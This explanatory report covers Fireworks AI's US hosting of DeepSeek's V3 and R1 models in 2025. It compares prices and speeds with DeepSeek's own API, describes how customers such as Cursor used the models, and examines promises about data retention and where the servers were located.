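# Fireworks AI and the US hosting of DeepSeek V3 and R1 in 2025

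## DeepSeek's open models and the case for an American host

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Within days American customers could use R1 without dealing with DeepSeek, because Fireworks AI, a company in California, was selling access to a copy on machines it ran. Fireworks already offered V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024, in the same way.

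R1 and V3 are open-weight models. DeepSeek put their weights, or parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training, online for anyone to download and run under the terms of a licence. Running a trained model to produce answers is called inference, and companies like Fireworks that do this for others, on their own or rented hardware, are called inference providers.

Seven engineers founded Fireworks in 2022. Bordeaux (2026), in the company profile *Fireworks AI*, writes that the founders left Meta together, but Fireworks AI's *Meet the Founding Team* says that one of them, Chenyu Zhao, had worked at Google instead. Four had worked at Meta on PyTorch, a software library that AI researchers use to build models, including the chief executive, Lin Qiao, who headed PyTorch there. Customers use the models Fireworks hosts through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive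 answers. They can share machines with other customers and pay by the token, a unit of text often shorter than a word (the "serverless" option), or reserve hardware and pay for the time (a "dedicated deployment"). According to Bordeaux, Fireworks served about 1,000 businesses and processed 140 billion tokens a day by July 2024.

### What DeepSeek released

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which 58 of the 61 layers each contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one more that processes every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 experts and picks eight, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their scores.

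A host therefore needs only as much computation as a much smaller model would require, but enough memory for the whole model, because the next token may use any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, roughly the precision in which DeepSeek published the weights, the model takes up about 671 gigabytes. Storing it needs nine of the 80-gigabyte H800 graphics processors (GPUs) that DeepSeek uses, before counting the memory for conversations. DeepSeek itself uses at least 32 GPUs to read prompts and another 320 to write answers. It chose those numbers to serve heavy traffic quickly and efficiently, and a host can manage with fewer. But even nine GPUs is a lot of hardware for a company that only wants to try out a model, so such a company may use an inference provider instead.

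R1 started from the same network. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers describe taking V3-Base, which is V3 before its training as an assistant, and making an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked each one for a correct result and the right format. The training then favoured answers that beat their group. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, its weight in the update depends on

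$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

so a correct answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training.

Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the model on selected answers and material unrelated to reasoning, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. None of this changed the architecture, and DeepSeek tags the R1 files "deepseek_v3" on Hugging Face, a site where developers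 publish models. A host already running V3 had therefore probably done most of the engineering for R1.

DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models on the same day as R1, the largest with 70 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2025). These are Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models, which DeepSeek trained further to reason like R1. They are much cheaper to host than R1, and a company that advertised "DeepSeek R1" in January 2025 might have meant one of them.

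DeepSeek released R1 and V3 under different licences. R1 came under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell the software, and DeepSeek urged readers to do so in its release note. V3 came under DeepSeek's own terms, in a separate licence file for the model that DeepSeek (2024) included when it uploaded V3 on 26 December. In a *DeepSeek-R1* thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor identified those terms as the DeepSeek License Agreement and said the MIT licence covered only V3's code.

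That agreement, which DeepSeek (2023) had drawn up more than a year earlier, expressly allows companies to host the model for third parties without paying DeepSeek, so Fireworks did not have to ask permission. However, a host must include DeepSeek's list of forbidden uses in its customer contracts and pass on a copy of the licence. The list covers all military use and fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights. Chinese law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the courts of Hangzhou. An American company with defence customers would have found V3 hard to use on those terms, but not R1. This difference lasted until 24 March 2025, when DeepSeek posted a new version of V3 under the MIT licence, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

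### Three routes for a prompt

An employee who "uses DeepSeek" to summarize a draft contract could be using DeepSeek's app, its API, or the same model weights on someone else's machines.

If an employee pastes a contract into DeepSeek's app or website and asks for a summary, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers, where DeepSeek's copy of the model writes the summary. Both the contract and the summary stay in her chat history, and DeepSeek's privacy policy applies to everything she typed. Her employer has no agreement with DeepSeek and may never learn that she shared the contract.

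Suppose that the employer's developers have built a summarising tool on DeepSeek's API. The employee sees only her company's tool, but it sends the contract to DeepSeek with an instruction to use "deepseek-reasoner", the API's name for R1, which again runs on DeepSeek's machines. Here, though, DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover her, because it excludes the end users of other developers' applications and leaves it to the developer to tell them how their data is handled (DeepSeek, 2025).

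On the third route, the developers point the same tool at Fireworks. The model there is identical to the one DeepSeek uploaded to Hugging Face, according to Fireworks AI's catalogue page *DeepSeek R1 (Fast)*. Fireworks' machines read the contract and write the summary, and DeepSeek gets neither the text nor any payment. The weights cannot send data to DeepSeek by themselves, because they are a very large table of numbers and the host's software does all the sending and receiving. The customer now has to trust Fireworks and whoever supplies its hardware. Some of the experts quoted in Digiday's *A deep(er) dive into DeepSeek's privacy policies* made the same distinction. They thought R1 could be safe enough for companies on a local machine or on American or European servers, and saw the bigger risk in DeepSeek's app, website and API.

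Moving the model to another host does not change what it learned in training. In an interview for *AI chipmaker Cerebras says it’s been ‘crushed with demand’ for China’s DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025), Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told users to expect a Chinese worldview in a DeepSeek model, even though he was selling access to it.

### Reasons to avoid DeepSeek's own service

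The clearest reason to use an American host was in DeepSeek's own privacy policy. In the version of 14 February 2025, the company told users that it stores the information it collects on servers in China. It also reserved the right to use what people type to train and improve its models, to keep that input for as long as the account exists, and to pass information to public authorities where it believes in good faith that this is necessary. Many American services reserve similar rights, but storing the data in China was unusual. BGR had already quoted the same sentence about Chinese servers in late January. In its policy of 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) still told users that it collects, processes and stores their data in China.

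On 27 January DeepSeek's API went down for about four hours, and V3 took longer to come back than R1, according to the copy of the company's notices in IsDown's *Outage in DeepSeek* (2025). That evening, Chinese time, DeepSeek (2025) opened a further incident covering both the API and the web chat, and did not close it until 8 February. This doesn't mean the service was down for all twelve days, since the company posted several fixes during that time and registered users could log in. DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and limited new registrations. Heavy demand may also have contributed, since IsDown's users reported "high traffic" messages during the first outage, but the cause made little difference to businesses with products built on the API.

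On 29 January, the cloud security firm Wiz disclosed that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet without a password. Wiz researchers had found it within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public web addresses; CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* dates the discovery to earlier in January. The database held more than a million log entries, going back to 6 January, with users' chat history in plain text, secret API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Anyone who found the database could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek promptly closed it after Wiz told the company. Wiz only listed what the database contained, and reported no sign that anyone else had copied the data.

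Of these three complaints, only the storage of data in China is an argument for an American host in particular, because DeepSeek could not have fixed it with better engineering. Customers tired of outages could have switched to any other provider, in any country. Those alarmed by the open database needed a more careful provider, and being in the United States does not make a company careful.

### Who was hosting, and since when

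Fireworks AI's catalogue page for V3, *DeepSeek V3*, has a creation date of 30 December 2024, only four days after DeepSeek uploaded the weights.

The date for R1 is less certain. Its catalogue entry has a creation date of 20 January 2025, the day of the release, but Fireworks could have created the entry before the model was available. Fireworks AI's *DeepSeek R1*, an undated blog post, invites readers to try R1, V3 and several of the distilled models, and includes a screenshot whose file name is stamped 24 January. The firmest evidence comes from a customer, Dust, which sells AI assistants to businesses. Dust's *New DeepSeek R1 Global Agent* (2025) announced on 29 January that the company was offering R1 through Fireworks, on servers in the United States. So R1 was running at Fireworks by 29 January, very likely by the 24th, and possibly from the day of its release.

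In the blog post, Fireworks called itself "one of the very few inference platforms" hosting DeepSeek models, but rivals were quickly adding them. Meyer reported on 30 January that Cerebras had begun offering the 70-billion-parameter distilled model on American servers, and that Groq, another chip company, and Perplexity, the AI answer engine company, had introduced DeepSeek models in the previous few days. Microsoft announced R1 on its Azure cloud on 29 January. Amazon's cloud business followed on 30 January, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-R1 now available as a fully managed serverless model in Amazon Bedrock*. Its customers at first had to deploy the model through a marketplace or import it themselves, and the fully managed version came later. Together AI (2025), perhaps Fireworks's closest competitor, described the full R1 and the distilled models as already available in a post of 31 January,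 but did not give a starting date.

If Fireworks published its post around 24 January, "very few" was probably fair. None of these rivals has an offer dated before the last days of the month, though Together AI may have started sooner, and smaller hosts could have begun without press coverage. By 30 January the phrase was out of date, because at least five other American companies offered R1 or a distilled version. It would have held up better as a claim about pay-per-token access to the full 671-billion-parameter R1, which few companies offered even then. Cerebras had only the distilled model, and Amazon left the deployment to the customer. Together AI made a similarly narrow claim on 31 January, calling itself "one of the only platforms" with both the full model and the distilled ones, which Fireworks also had.

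The sales pitch changed during the same ten days. Fireworks's post compared R1 with the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued for R1 on cost, speed, its open licence and freedom from rate limits. It did not mention where Fireworks's or DeepSeek's servers were. By 30 January, after the outages and the Wiz report, Feldman was making location the main point. He told Meyer that people who used DeepSeek's app were sending their data to China and should use an American host instead. Together AI later advertised R1 in its own data centres, with no data going back to DeepSeek.

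## What Fireworks charged, how fast it ran, and what users said

In January 2025 Fireworks charged $8 per million tokens for R1, for both input (the prompt) and output (the answer). DeepSeek charged $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, the closed reasoning model that Fireworks compared with R1 in its January blog post. *DeepSeek R1: Comparing Pricing and Speed Across Providers* (Zhu Liang, 2025) lists the rates of several other hosts, collected in the last days of the month.

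The output price matters most with a reasoning model, because the customer also pays for the intermediate steps. At Fireworks' rate of $8 per million tokens, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens cost 8 cents.

| Host and model, January 2025 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | $0.510 |
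| Fireworks, R1 | $8.00 | $8.00 | $0.080 |
| Together AI, R1 | $7.00 | $7.00 | $0.070 |
| DeepInfra, R1 | $0.85 | $2.50 | $0.022 |
| Hyperbolic, R1 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.020 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $0.019 |

Fireworks told readers that R1 cost 15% to 50% of what they would spend on o1, and probably closer to 15%. For this request the figure is 16%. More generally, if $s$ is the share of tokens that are input, Fireworks' price as a fraction of o1's is

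$$\frac{8}{15s + 60(1-s)}$$

which runs from 13% when everything is output to 53% when everything is input. To reach 50%, input would have to make up about 98% of the tokens, and a reasoning model rarely writes so little. So the claim was fair, assuming that the two models write answers of similar length.

Fireworks did not mention DeepSeek's price, which was about a quarter of what Fireworks charged for this request. The gap was wider for long documents because Fireworks charged over 14 times as much as DeepSeek for input. A request with 50,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output cost 44 cents at Fireworks and about 4 cents at DeepSeek.

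V3 was much cheaper than R1 at both companies, though its rates are less certain. DeepSeek charged roughly $1 per million output tokens in May 2025, judging by LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which puts $0.20 at about a fifth of DeepSeek's price. Fireworks most likely charged $0.90 for both input and output in early 2025, since an undated price summary by Metronome, a billing-software company, gives that as its general rate for models above 16 billion parameters. QuickSilver Pro, a competitor, listed Fireworks' V3 at $0.30 for input and $0.90 for output in April 2026. xpay's *Fireworks AI Pricing* lists $0.56 and $1.68 for 3 May 2026, perhaps for a later version of the model.

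If the $0.90 price for V3 is right, Fireworks charged almost nine times as much per token for R1 as for V3, though a token takes about the same computation on either model.

### Why an outside host charged more

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, ran R1 through Fireworks. In the forum thread *Potential concern with Deepseek R1*, a Cursor employee attributed the price gap to DeepSeek "likely discounting" its API to attract users. Liang suggested the same explanation, but said DeepSeek might also have found ways to run the model more cheaply than anyone else.

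Red Hat (2025), a software company that helps develop the open-source inference program vLLM, pointed out that R1 is too large to fit on a standard server with eight H100 GPUs. A host therefore had to link two such servers or use GPUs with more memory, such as the H200, eight of which hold 1,128 gigabytes.

Those GPUs cost the same whether they serve one customer or hundreds. To produce a token, a GPU must read the relevant weights from memory, which takes much of the time. If the host processes many requests in a batch, it can read the weights once for all of them. In an ordinary model, a batch of 128 requests cuts the reading per token to 1/128.

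A mixture-of-experts model gains much less from a batch of that size, because different requests need different experts, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains. Suppose the router picked 8 of the 256 experts at random for each token. A batch of $B$ tokens would then use, on average,

$$256\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{8}{256}\right)^{B}\right)$$

experts in each layer. One token uses 8 experts. A batch of 128 uses about 252, or two per token, so batching has cut the reading only fourfold. With 2,048 tokens the layer still has only 256 experts to read, an eighth of an expert per token. R1 becomes cheap to run only when a host has a great many customers at once.

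DeepSeek had the customers and had built software to serve them. The software spreads the model's experts across many GPUs, so each GPU holds only a few and the batches can be much larger, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an English version of the company's own account.

The developers of SGLang, another open-source inference program, tested how much this saves. They ran V3 on 96 rented H100s, first splitting every layer across pairs of servers, with 16 GPUs per pair. Then they spread the experts across 72 GPUs, as DeepSeek does, and used separate machines to process prompts. With this setup, each eight-GPU server generated about 22,300 tokens a second, 5.2 times as many as before, mostly because the batches were four times larger. LMSYS puts the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which implies a rent of about $2 per GPU-hour. This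 cost is close to a minimum because the test assumed that the machines were always full and that the arrangement of experts was tailored to the test data.

The slower setup would have cost about $1 per million output tokens on the same assumptions. At that efficiency, a host's costs would have reached $8 only if its GPUs sat idle almost seven-eighths of the time. But the setup used software from May 2025. DeepSeek had released several of its own tools for running the model only in late February, and Red Hat reported in March that support for DeepSeek's compressed way of storing conversations had raised the number of tokens vLLM could hold from 67,000 to 650,000. Fireworks has its own software, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but in January every outside host had only just received the model.

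DeepSeek published its costs on 1 March 2025, in a post on the Chinese site Zhihu, as Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reported. Running V3 and R1 for a day cost $87,072, if each H800 GPU rented for $2 an hour, which works out at about 1,800 GPUs. Had DeepSeek billed every token at R1's rates, it would have taken in $562,027, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. The margin DeepSeek gave is the profit divided by the cost:

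$$\frac{562{,}027 - 87{,}072}{87{,}072} \approx 545\%$$

DeepSeek said its real revenue was much lower, because V3 was cheaper than R1, the app and website were free, and it gave discounts at night. Those caveats matter much more for whether DeepSeek made money overall than for whether it sold R1 at a loss. At its list price, R1 would have brought in about 6.5 times the GPU rent.

So the Cursor employee's guess was probably wrong, at least if "discounting" means charging less than it cost to run the model. The figures are DeepSeek's own, cover a single day about a month after he wrote, and leave out research and training. But the SGLang team came within about 7% of DeepSeek's reported throughput on different hardware (with one of the model's features simulated), so the efficiency behind the figures is believable.

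DeepSeek also saved money by giving its users a worse service. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek Debrief* that in May 2025 DeepSeek's customers waited many seconds for the first token, and that the model could take into account only 64,000 tokens of text at once (its context window). They attribute the low price largely to very big batches, which cut the cost per token but slow the answers, and think DeepSeek chose this to keep its GPUs free for research.

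A user on the forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, thought $8 was too much for R1. In *DeepSeek provider support?*, written around 28 January, the user compared Fireworks' rate with DeepSeek's and accused Fireworks of "scalping". Together AI charged $7, which suggests that Fireworks' price was not unusual among the larger hosts. But Hyperbolic charged $2 for what it presented as the same model, and Fireworks apparently charged far less for V3, which is no easier to run per token.

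The research firm Sacra, in its company profile *Fireworks AI*, puts Fireworks' gross margin at about 50%, so if R1 had been typical, about $4 of the $8 would have gone on costs. That figure is a company-wide average from a later year, so the margin on R1 in January could have been much higher, or negative if the GPUs were mostly idle. Hardware costs alone don't seem to explain the $8 price, but "scalping" is too strong a word for it. The most likely explanation is some mixture of immature software, uncertain demand and a price set with o1's $60 in mind.

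### How the price changed

By May 2025 Fireworks had split its pay-per-token R1 service into two endpoints, the addresses that customers' software sends requests to. The "Fast" endpoint responded more quickly than "Basic" and cost more per token. Fireworks said both served the same model, with no difference in quality or numerical precision.

Maxim AI's *deepseek-r1 Cost Calculator* lists Fast at $3 for input and $8 for output. Its *deepseek-r1-basic Cost Calculator* lists Basic at $0.55 and $2.19, the same rates DeepSeek had charged in January. Both tables are undated, so Basic may not have had that rate from the start. The request above would cost 7 cents on Fast and 1.9 cents on Basic. Fireworks did not explain the price difference, but Basic was probably cheaper because it ran in larger batches, with more customers sharing each GPU. Customers who could accept slower answers no longer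 had to pay extra to avoid DeepSeek's own service.

In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, R1-0528. Fireworks charged $3 and $8 for this version too, according to LangDB's September 2025 listing, *deepseek-r1-05-28 by fireworksai*. Metronome gives lower rates, $1.35 and $5.40, which may be from a later date. QuickSilver Pro still listed Fireworks' R1 at $3 and $8 in April 2026, but it was advertising its own cheaper service and had little reason to look for a lower figure.

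By October 2026 Fireworks no longer sold the original R1 by the token. Its catalogue page lists the model as available only on dedicated GPUs. An H200 costs $8 an hour on the company's November 2026 price list, so a server with eight of them costs $64 an hour. A customer would have to send that server 800 requests an hour, each with 2,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens, to pay as little per request as in January 2025.

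R1 is also missing from that list's pay-per-token section. The DeepSeek model listed there is V4.1 Flash, at $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output. The same request costs about 1 cent, an eighth of the January 2025 price, before the surcharge for processing only in the United States. Cheaper GPUs can't explain the most recent part of that fall, because Fireworks' hourly rate for an H100 rose from $6 in May 2026, according to xpay, to $8 in November.

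### Speed

In a January blog post, Fireworks promised that its version of R1 would be faster and cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet "once Fireworks optimizations are complete".

Between 29 and 31 January, Liang timed the output of several hosts with a script and took the median. DeepSeek's API generated about 34 tokens a second, Hyperbolic 23, Fireworks 16, Together AI 10 and Microsoft's Azure 5. At those speeds, an answer of 8,000 tokens would take about four minutes from DeepSeek and more than eight from Fireworks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 84 tokens a second, could generate that much in a minute and a half, and its answers would usually be shorter because it didn't reason at length first. Liang kept a host's best result if it later slowed down, so his figures somewhat overstate every host's speed. Fireworks had one clear advantage over DeepSeek, a context window of 160,000 tokens against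 64,000, which matters to programmers who want a model to read a lot of code.

A news report from the following week fits his result. Best of AI's *AI startups struggle for fast access to DeepSeek models* (2025), a summary of a Business Insider story, reports that startups were having trouble finding a fast, reliable host, and that Fireworks was the most consistent but ran at half the speed of DeepSeek's API.

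A host can normally run a model faster by using smaller batches, but this costs more. In January Fireworks was slower than DeepSeek and about four times as expensive, so it can't simply have chosen a different balance between speed and cost. Unfinished software, as Fireworks itself said, or too few GPUs for the sudden demand would explain it better.

The best check would be measurements from early 2025 by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests hosts continuously. Its 2026 list of hosts for the January R1 omits Fireworks, and *DeepSeek R1 0528 (May '25) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* also omits it as of April 2026. The R1-0528 results do show how much speed depends on the host. The fastest service, from Nebius, generated 238 tokens a second and the slowest, from Novita, generated 27, though Nebius ran the model at reduced numerical precision.

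All the later speed figures for Fireworks come from the company. It announced faster deployments of R1 by April 2025. It also reported more than 250 tokens a second for V3 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, according to Sacra's *Groq co-design cuts token costs*. By June 2026 it was advertising "up to 389 tokens per second" in *DeepSeek on Fireworks*, without specifying the DeepSeek model or prompt length. That maximum can't be compared with Liang's medians, but Fireworks very probably became much faster, since other hosts reached similar speeds with R1-0528.

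### Complaints from Cursor's users

People who used R1 in Cursor were using Fireworks indirectly, and many of them learned this only from Cursor's forum. In *Potential concern with Deepseek R1*, a Cursor employee told users that the company ran DeepSeek's models on Fireworks, with which it already had privacy and security agreements. Each R1 request counted as a full premium request, while V3 requests did not count as premium. Subscribers got 500 fast premium requests a month. Some users asked for R1 to count as a third or a fifth of a request because DeepSeek charged so little for it. The employee replied that running R1 privately cost Cursor more than users might expect from DeepSeek's prices, and that the company was working on speed and cost.

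His argument about Cursor's own costs is sound. At $8 per million tokens, a request with 8,000 tokens of output cost Cursor 8 cents, unless it had negotiated a discount. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also counted as one premium request, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If it answered the same prompt in 1,000 tokens, the request cost about 2 cents.

Soon afterwards a user opened a second thread, *Exploring Offical Provider Options for DeepSeek Integration in Cursor*, to ask why the company didn't use DeepSeek's own service. The user wrote that the built-in R1 had noticeably different response times and often needed extra prompting before it produced any code. Another post compared it to "a chocolate teapot" and asked for a way to switch provider.

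The complaint about speed agrees with Liang's measurements. The complaint about quality is much harder to assess because nobody in the thread posted answers from both services to the same prompt. Cursor also adds its own instructions and selects which code the model sees, so a worse answer may have had nothing to do with Fireworks. These users may not even have had the full R1. When someone asked in the first thread whether Cursor ran the 671-billion-parameter model, the employee said he would be surprised if it did, and later said he was still waiting to hear from his colleagues. A smaller distilled model would explain weaker code well, but so would several other things.

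The threads are good evidence of what Cursor's staff told customers, and they show that some customers were annoyed. They can't be used to estimate how many, because satisfied users have little reason to post and a few people wrote several of the angriest messages.

The replies were mostly about privacy. A participant called Jake, who seems to have worked at Cursor but said he was speaking for himself, wrote that he and many other users did not want to send their code to China. Those who didn't mind could connect Cursor to DeepSeek with their own API key, though the key would not work in Composer, one of the editor's features. Some users called this politics and wanted the faster service. But one user, whose employer supplied the government, could justify using American servers at work but not Chinese ones.

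## Where prompts went and what was kept

Cursor's staff told users who did not want their code sent to China that its DeepSeek models were "US-hosted". That phrase combines three separate promises: that DeepSeek never receives the prompt, that the company running the model doesn't store it, and that the machines are in the United States. Each can be true without the others. For example, a company with servers only in Virginia could still store every prompt for years.

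Customers also care about server location and prompt storage for different reasons. For someone worried about the Chinese government, a server in Frankfurt is about as good as one in Ohio, as long as DeepSeek receives no data. In *Exploring Offical Provider Options for DeepSeek Integration in Cursor*, the user whose employer supplied the government could justify infrastructure from "western allies", which is a looser requirement than US hosting. Storage matters more to a company that fears leaks or lawsuits, since nobody can steal or subpoena a prompt that no longer exists. Only customers bound by a rule or contract that names the United States strictly need the servers to be there.

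### What reached DeepSeek

Cursor announced R1 and V3 in *0.45.x · Changelog*, the release notes for the version that users had by late January 2025, and added, "We self-host these models in the US." "Self-host" was a loose term. In the forum thread *Privacy policy of Deepseek*, Cursor's staff wrote that the company ran V3 on "our own procured infrastructure", with Fireworks as its provider, and did not use DeepSeek's API. But in *Please add R1 from DeepSeek*, they told users that Fireworks ran R1 "on their own equipment" and that Cursor reached it through an API. The second description fits better with Cursor's other statements, including its hope that Fireworks would soon add capacity.

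Cursor said in *Potential concern with Deepseek R1* that it avoided DeepSeek's API because it had no privacy agreement with DeepSeek. In *Are deepseek-r1 and deepseek-V3 distilled versions in cursor*, staff told users that both models were the full versions. Their answer was firmer than that of a colleague who had doubted that Cursor ran the 671-billion-parameter R1, and it makes a distilled model a less likely explanation for the weak code some users complained about.

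Other customers also named Fireworks. Sourcegraph sells code search and an AI coding assistant. In the thread *Deepseek v3 location* on its forum, a user who did not want any data going to China asked who hosted V3. The answer was that Fireworks hosted V3 and every other DeepSeek model Sourcegraph used. The user then noticed that the assistant's autocomplete also seemed to run on a small DeepSeek model, so choosing a model other than V3 would not have been enough to avoid DeepSeek's models. Dust also named Fireworks when it added R1 on 29 January, at first only for customers with the feature switched on.

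Poe, an app that offers chatbots from many companies, had a V3 bot from Fireworks by December 31, 2024, judging by the timestamp in *Deepseek-V3-FW*, a copy of the bot's listing from October 2025. The bot's description stated that users' data went to Fireworks.

Fireworks AI itself made the same promise in an FAQ on its DeepSeek models, which said that DeepSeek had no access to customers' requests or outputs and that Fireworks did not pass requests on to DeepSeek's API. The surviving copy dates from 7 October 2025, so this may not be what Fireworks told customers in January.

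The promise is easy to keep because the weights are only numbers and can't send data anywhere. The host's software uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

Prompt data could still leave the host in two ways. A host could run program code from DeepSeek alongside the weights, and that code could in principle send data anywhere, but Fireworks used its own inference software. A customer could also connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and the model could then include part of a prompt in a request to an outside site. Fireworks wrote in the FAQ that R1 did not natively support calling tools, so customers would have had to build that connection themselves.

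A dishonest host could also have forwarded each request to DeepSeek instead of running the model itself. At January's prices, it could have kept most of the $8 per million tokens. Fireworks denied doing this, and some technical evidence supports the denial. R1 had a much longer context window at Fireworks than on DeepSeek's own API, so if the longer window worked as advertised, Fireworks can't simply have been passing prompts along. Its speed was also very different from DeepSeek's, though a middleman could have slowed the answers down.

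So the claim that DeepSeek received nothing is well supported, even though the customers were probably repeating what Fireworks had told them.

### What Fireworks stored

The exact wording of Fireworks' retention policy in January 2025 is unknown. By mid-2025, Fireworks AI's *Enterprise grade performance and reliability* guaranteed "no data retention", and the DeepSeek FAQ promised zero retention by default. The details of the policy come from 2026.

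According to the 25 May 2026 version of Fireworks AI's *Zero Data Retention*, prompts and answers to open models exist only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and only while Fireworks is handling the request. Prompt caching can extend this to several minutes. The host keeps its calculations (the KV cache) and some of the prompt data in memory so that it can reuse the calculations if the customer sends another request that begins with the same text, such as a long document or the conversation so far. Fireworks also logs metadata such as the number of tokens in each request, which it would need to bill by the token.

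The policy had exceptions. Customers could agree to let Fireworks log their prompts for certain advanced features, such as its FireOptimizer tuning service. A larger exception was the Responses API, which saved a conversation so that the customer's software didn't have to resend it each time. By default, Fireworks stored the prompts, answers and tool calls from this API for 30 days, though customers could turn storage off or delete the record. A developer who had read only the words "zero data retention" could therefore easily have left a month of conversations on Fireworks' servers.

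By 2 December 2026, Fireworks AI had added an exception to *Zero data retention* for its Batch API, which has to store large files of requests before processing them. The company now described 30 days as the maximum retention period for the Responses API and said many records disappeared within about an hour. Enterprise account administrators could also have Fireworks reject any request that would leave customer content in storage.

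It is unclear how much of this applied to R1 in its first weeks. The Responses API exception could not have applied, because Fireworks modelled that interface on one that OpenAI introduced only in March 2025. Something like the basic rule probably applied to ordinary R1 requests, since Cursor's staff were already referring to a privacy agreement with Fireworks, but they did not publish its terms.

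Any promise from Fireworks about prompts would have covered only its own handling of them. A prompt typed into Cursor goes first to Cursor's servers, mostly on Amazon's cloud, and then to the company running the model. When a user asked about DeepSeek's logging in *Deepseek Integration and Data Privacy Concern*, Cursor's staff replied that Cursor's privacy policy would apply to the DeepSeek models. The listing on Poe likewise referred users to Poe's policy.

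What Fireworks kept from Cursor users could also depend on a setting in the editor. Cursor's *安全* ("Security"), a Chinese-language version of the company's security page from 16 April 2026, describes a zero-retention agreement with Fireworks for users in Privacy Mode. If users chose to share data, Fireworks could temporarily store their prompts and answers to speed up its service. A similar rule seems to have existed a year earlier. Equal Experts' *Cursor* (2025), which the consultancy generated with ChatGPT on 1 April 2025, says that Fireworks might keep prompts when Privacy Mode was off, and that this was the default for individual users. An AI-written report is weak evidence, and both descriptions concern Cursor's own models, which Fireworks also hosted. Still, Cursor users in early 2025 could not safely assume that "US-hosted" meant "not stored" without checking the setting.

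### Which country the servers were in

Cursor and Dust both said the DeepSeek servers were in the United States. Sourcegraph's reply did not mention a country, and the Poe listing described Fireworks as "a US-based company", which does not establish where its servers are.

Fireworks gave a broader answer in its DeepSeek FAQ, which said the servers were in "North America and the EU". Fireworks may have written the page in spring 2025, since it covers the cheaper "Basic" version of R1, which existed by May, but does not mention the update DeepSeek released that month. It had certainly written the page by October.

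Both accounts could be right if Fireworks started in the United States and added European servers as demand grew. This seems the most likely explanation, because R1 needed large and scarce machines and a host would naturally have begun with a few sites. Cursor or Dust may instead have arranged specifically for American servers, or their staff may have heard that Fireworks was an American company and assumed its servers were in the United States.

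No Fireworks AI page from early 2025 is known to have promised processing only in the United States. Neither its January post on R1 nor its catalogue page for the model, *DeepSeek-R1*, as it stood on 20 May, mentioned location. In the teaser for a spring post on faster DeepSeek deployments, Fireworks AI advertised new GPU options, speed and developer tools. An automated summary of that post by Plushcap, a site that tracks technology companies' blogs, mentions "secure hosting" but no country. By mid-2025 Fireworks AI was offering "full support for data residency", which let customers have their data processed in a particular place but did not guarantee that every request stayed there. Baseten, a rival host, named the locations in the title of its post, *Private, secure DeepSeek-R1 in production in US & EU data centers*.

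Later documents show why a general promise of American processing would have been hard to keep on shared machines. Fireworks AI's *Regions*, as of 7 June 2026, said that the company routed serverless requests across all available regions for the fastest and most reliable service, and that customers could not restrict them to one place. Customers who needed a particular region had to reserve hardware there. The page listed 19 locations for reserved hardware: 14 in the United States, two in Iceland, two in Tokyo and one in Frankfurt.

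Even that list was probably incomplete. On 2 March 2026, Cursor's *安全性*, another Chinese-language version of its security page, listed the Fireworks servers for Cursor's own models as being in the "US, Europe, or Japan". By 16 April Cursor had added Canada and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is on Fireworks' June list. Fireworks mentions further regions that are not generally available, so Cursor may have been using some of them.

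Fireworks then began selling US-only processing as an extra. On 27 July 2026, its *US-only Serverless* listed one model, Kimi K3, at 10% above the normal price. By 4 November, Fireworks offered the option for "select models" and had raised the surcharge to 50%, except on one model that had no surcharge. At the November rates, a Kimi K3 request with 2,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens costs 12.6 cents before any surcharge. A 10% surcharge adds 1.3 cents, and a 50% surcharge adds 6.3 cents.

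The 50% surcharge also applies to reserved hardware, which is now the only way Fireworks offers R1. Keeping the original R1 in one region on a server with eight H200s would therefore cost $96 an hour instead of $64.

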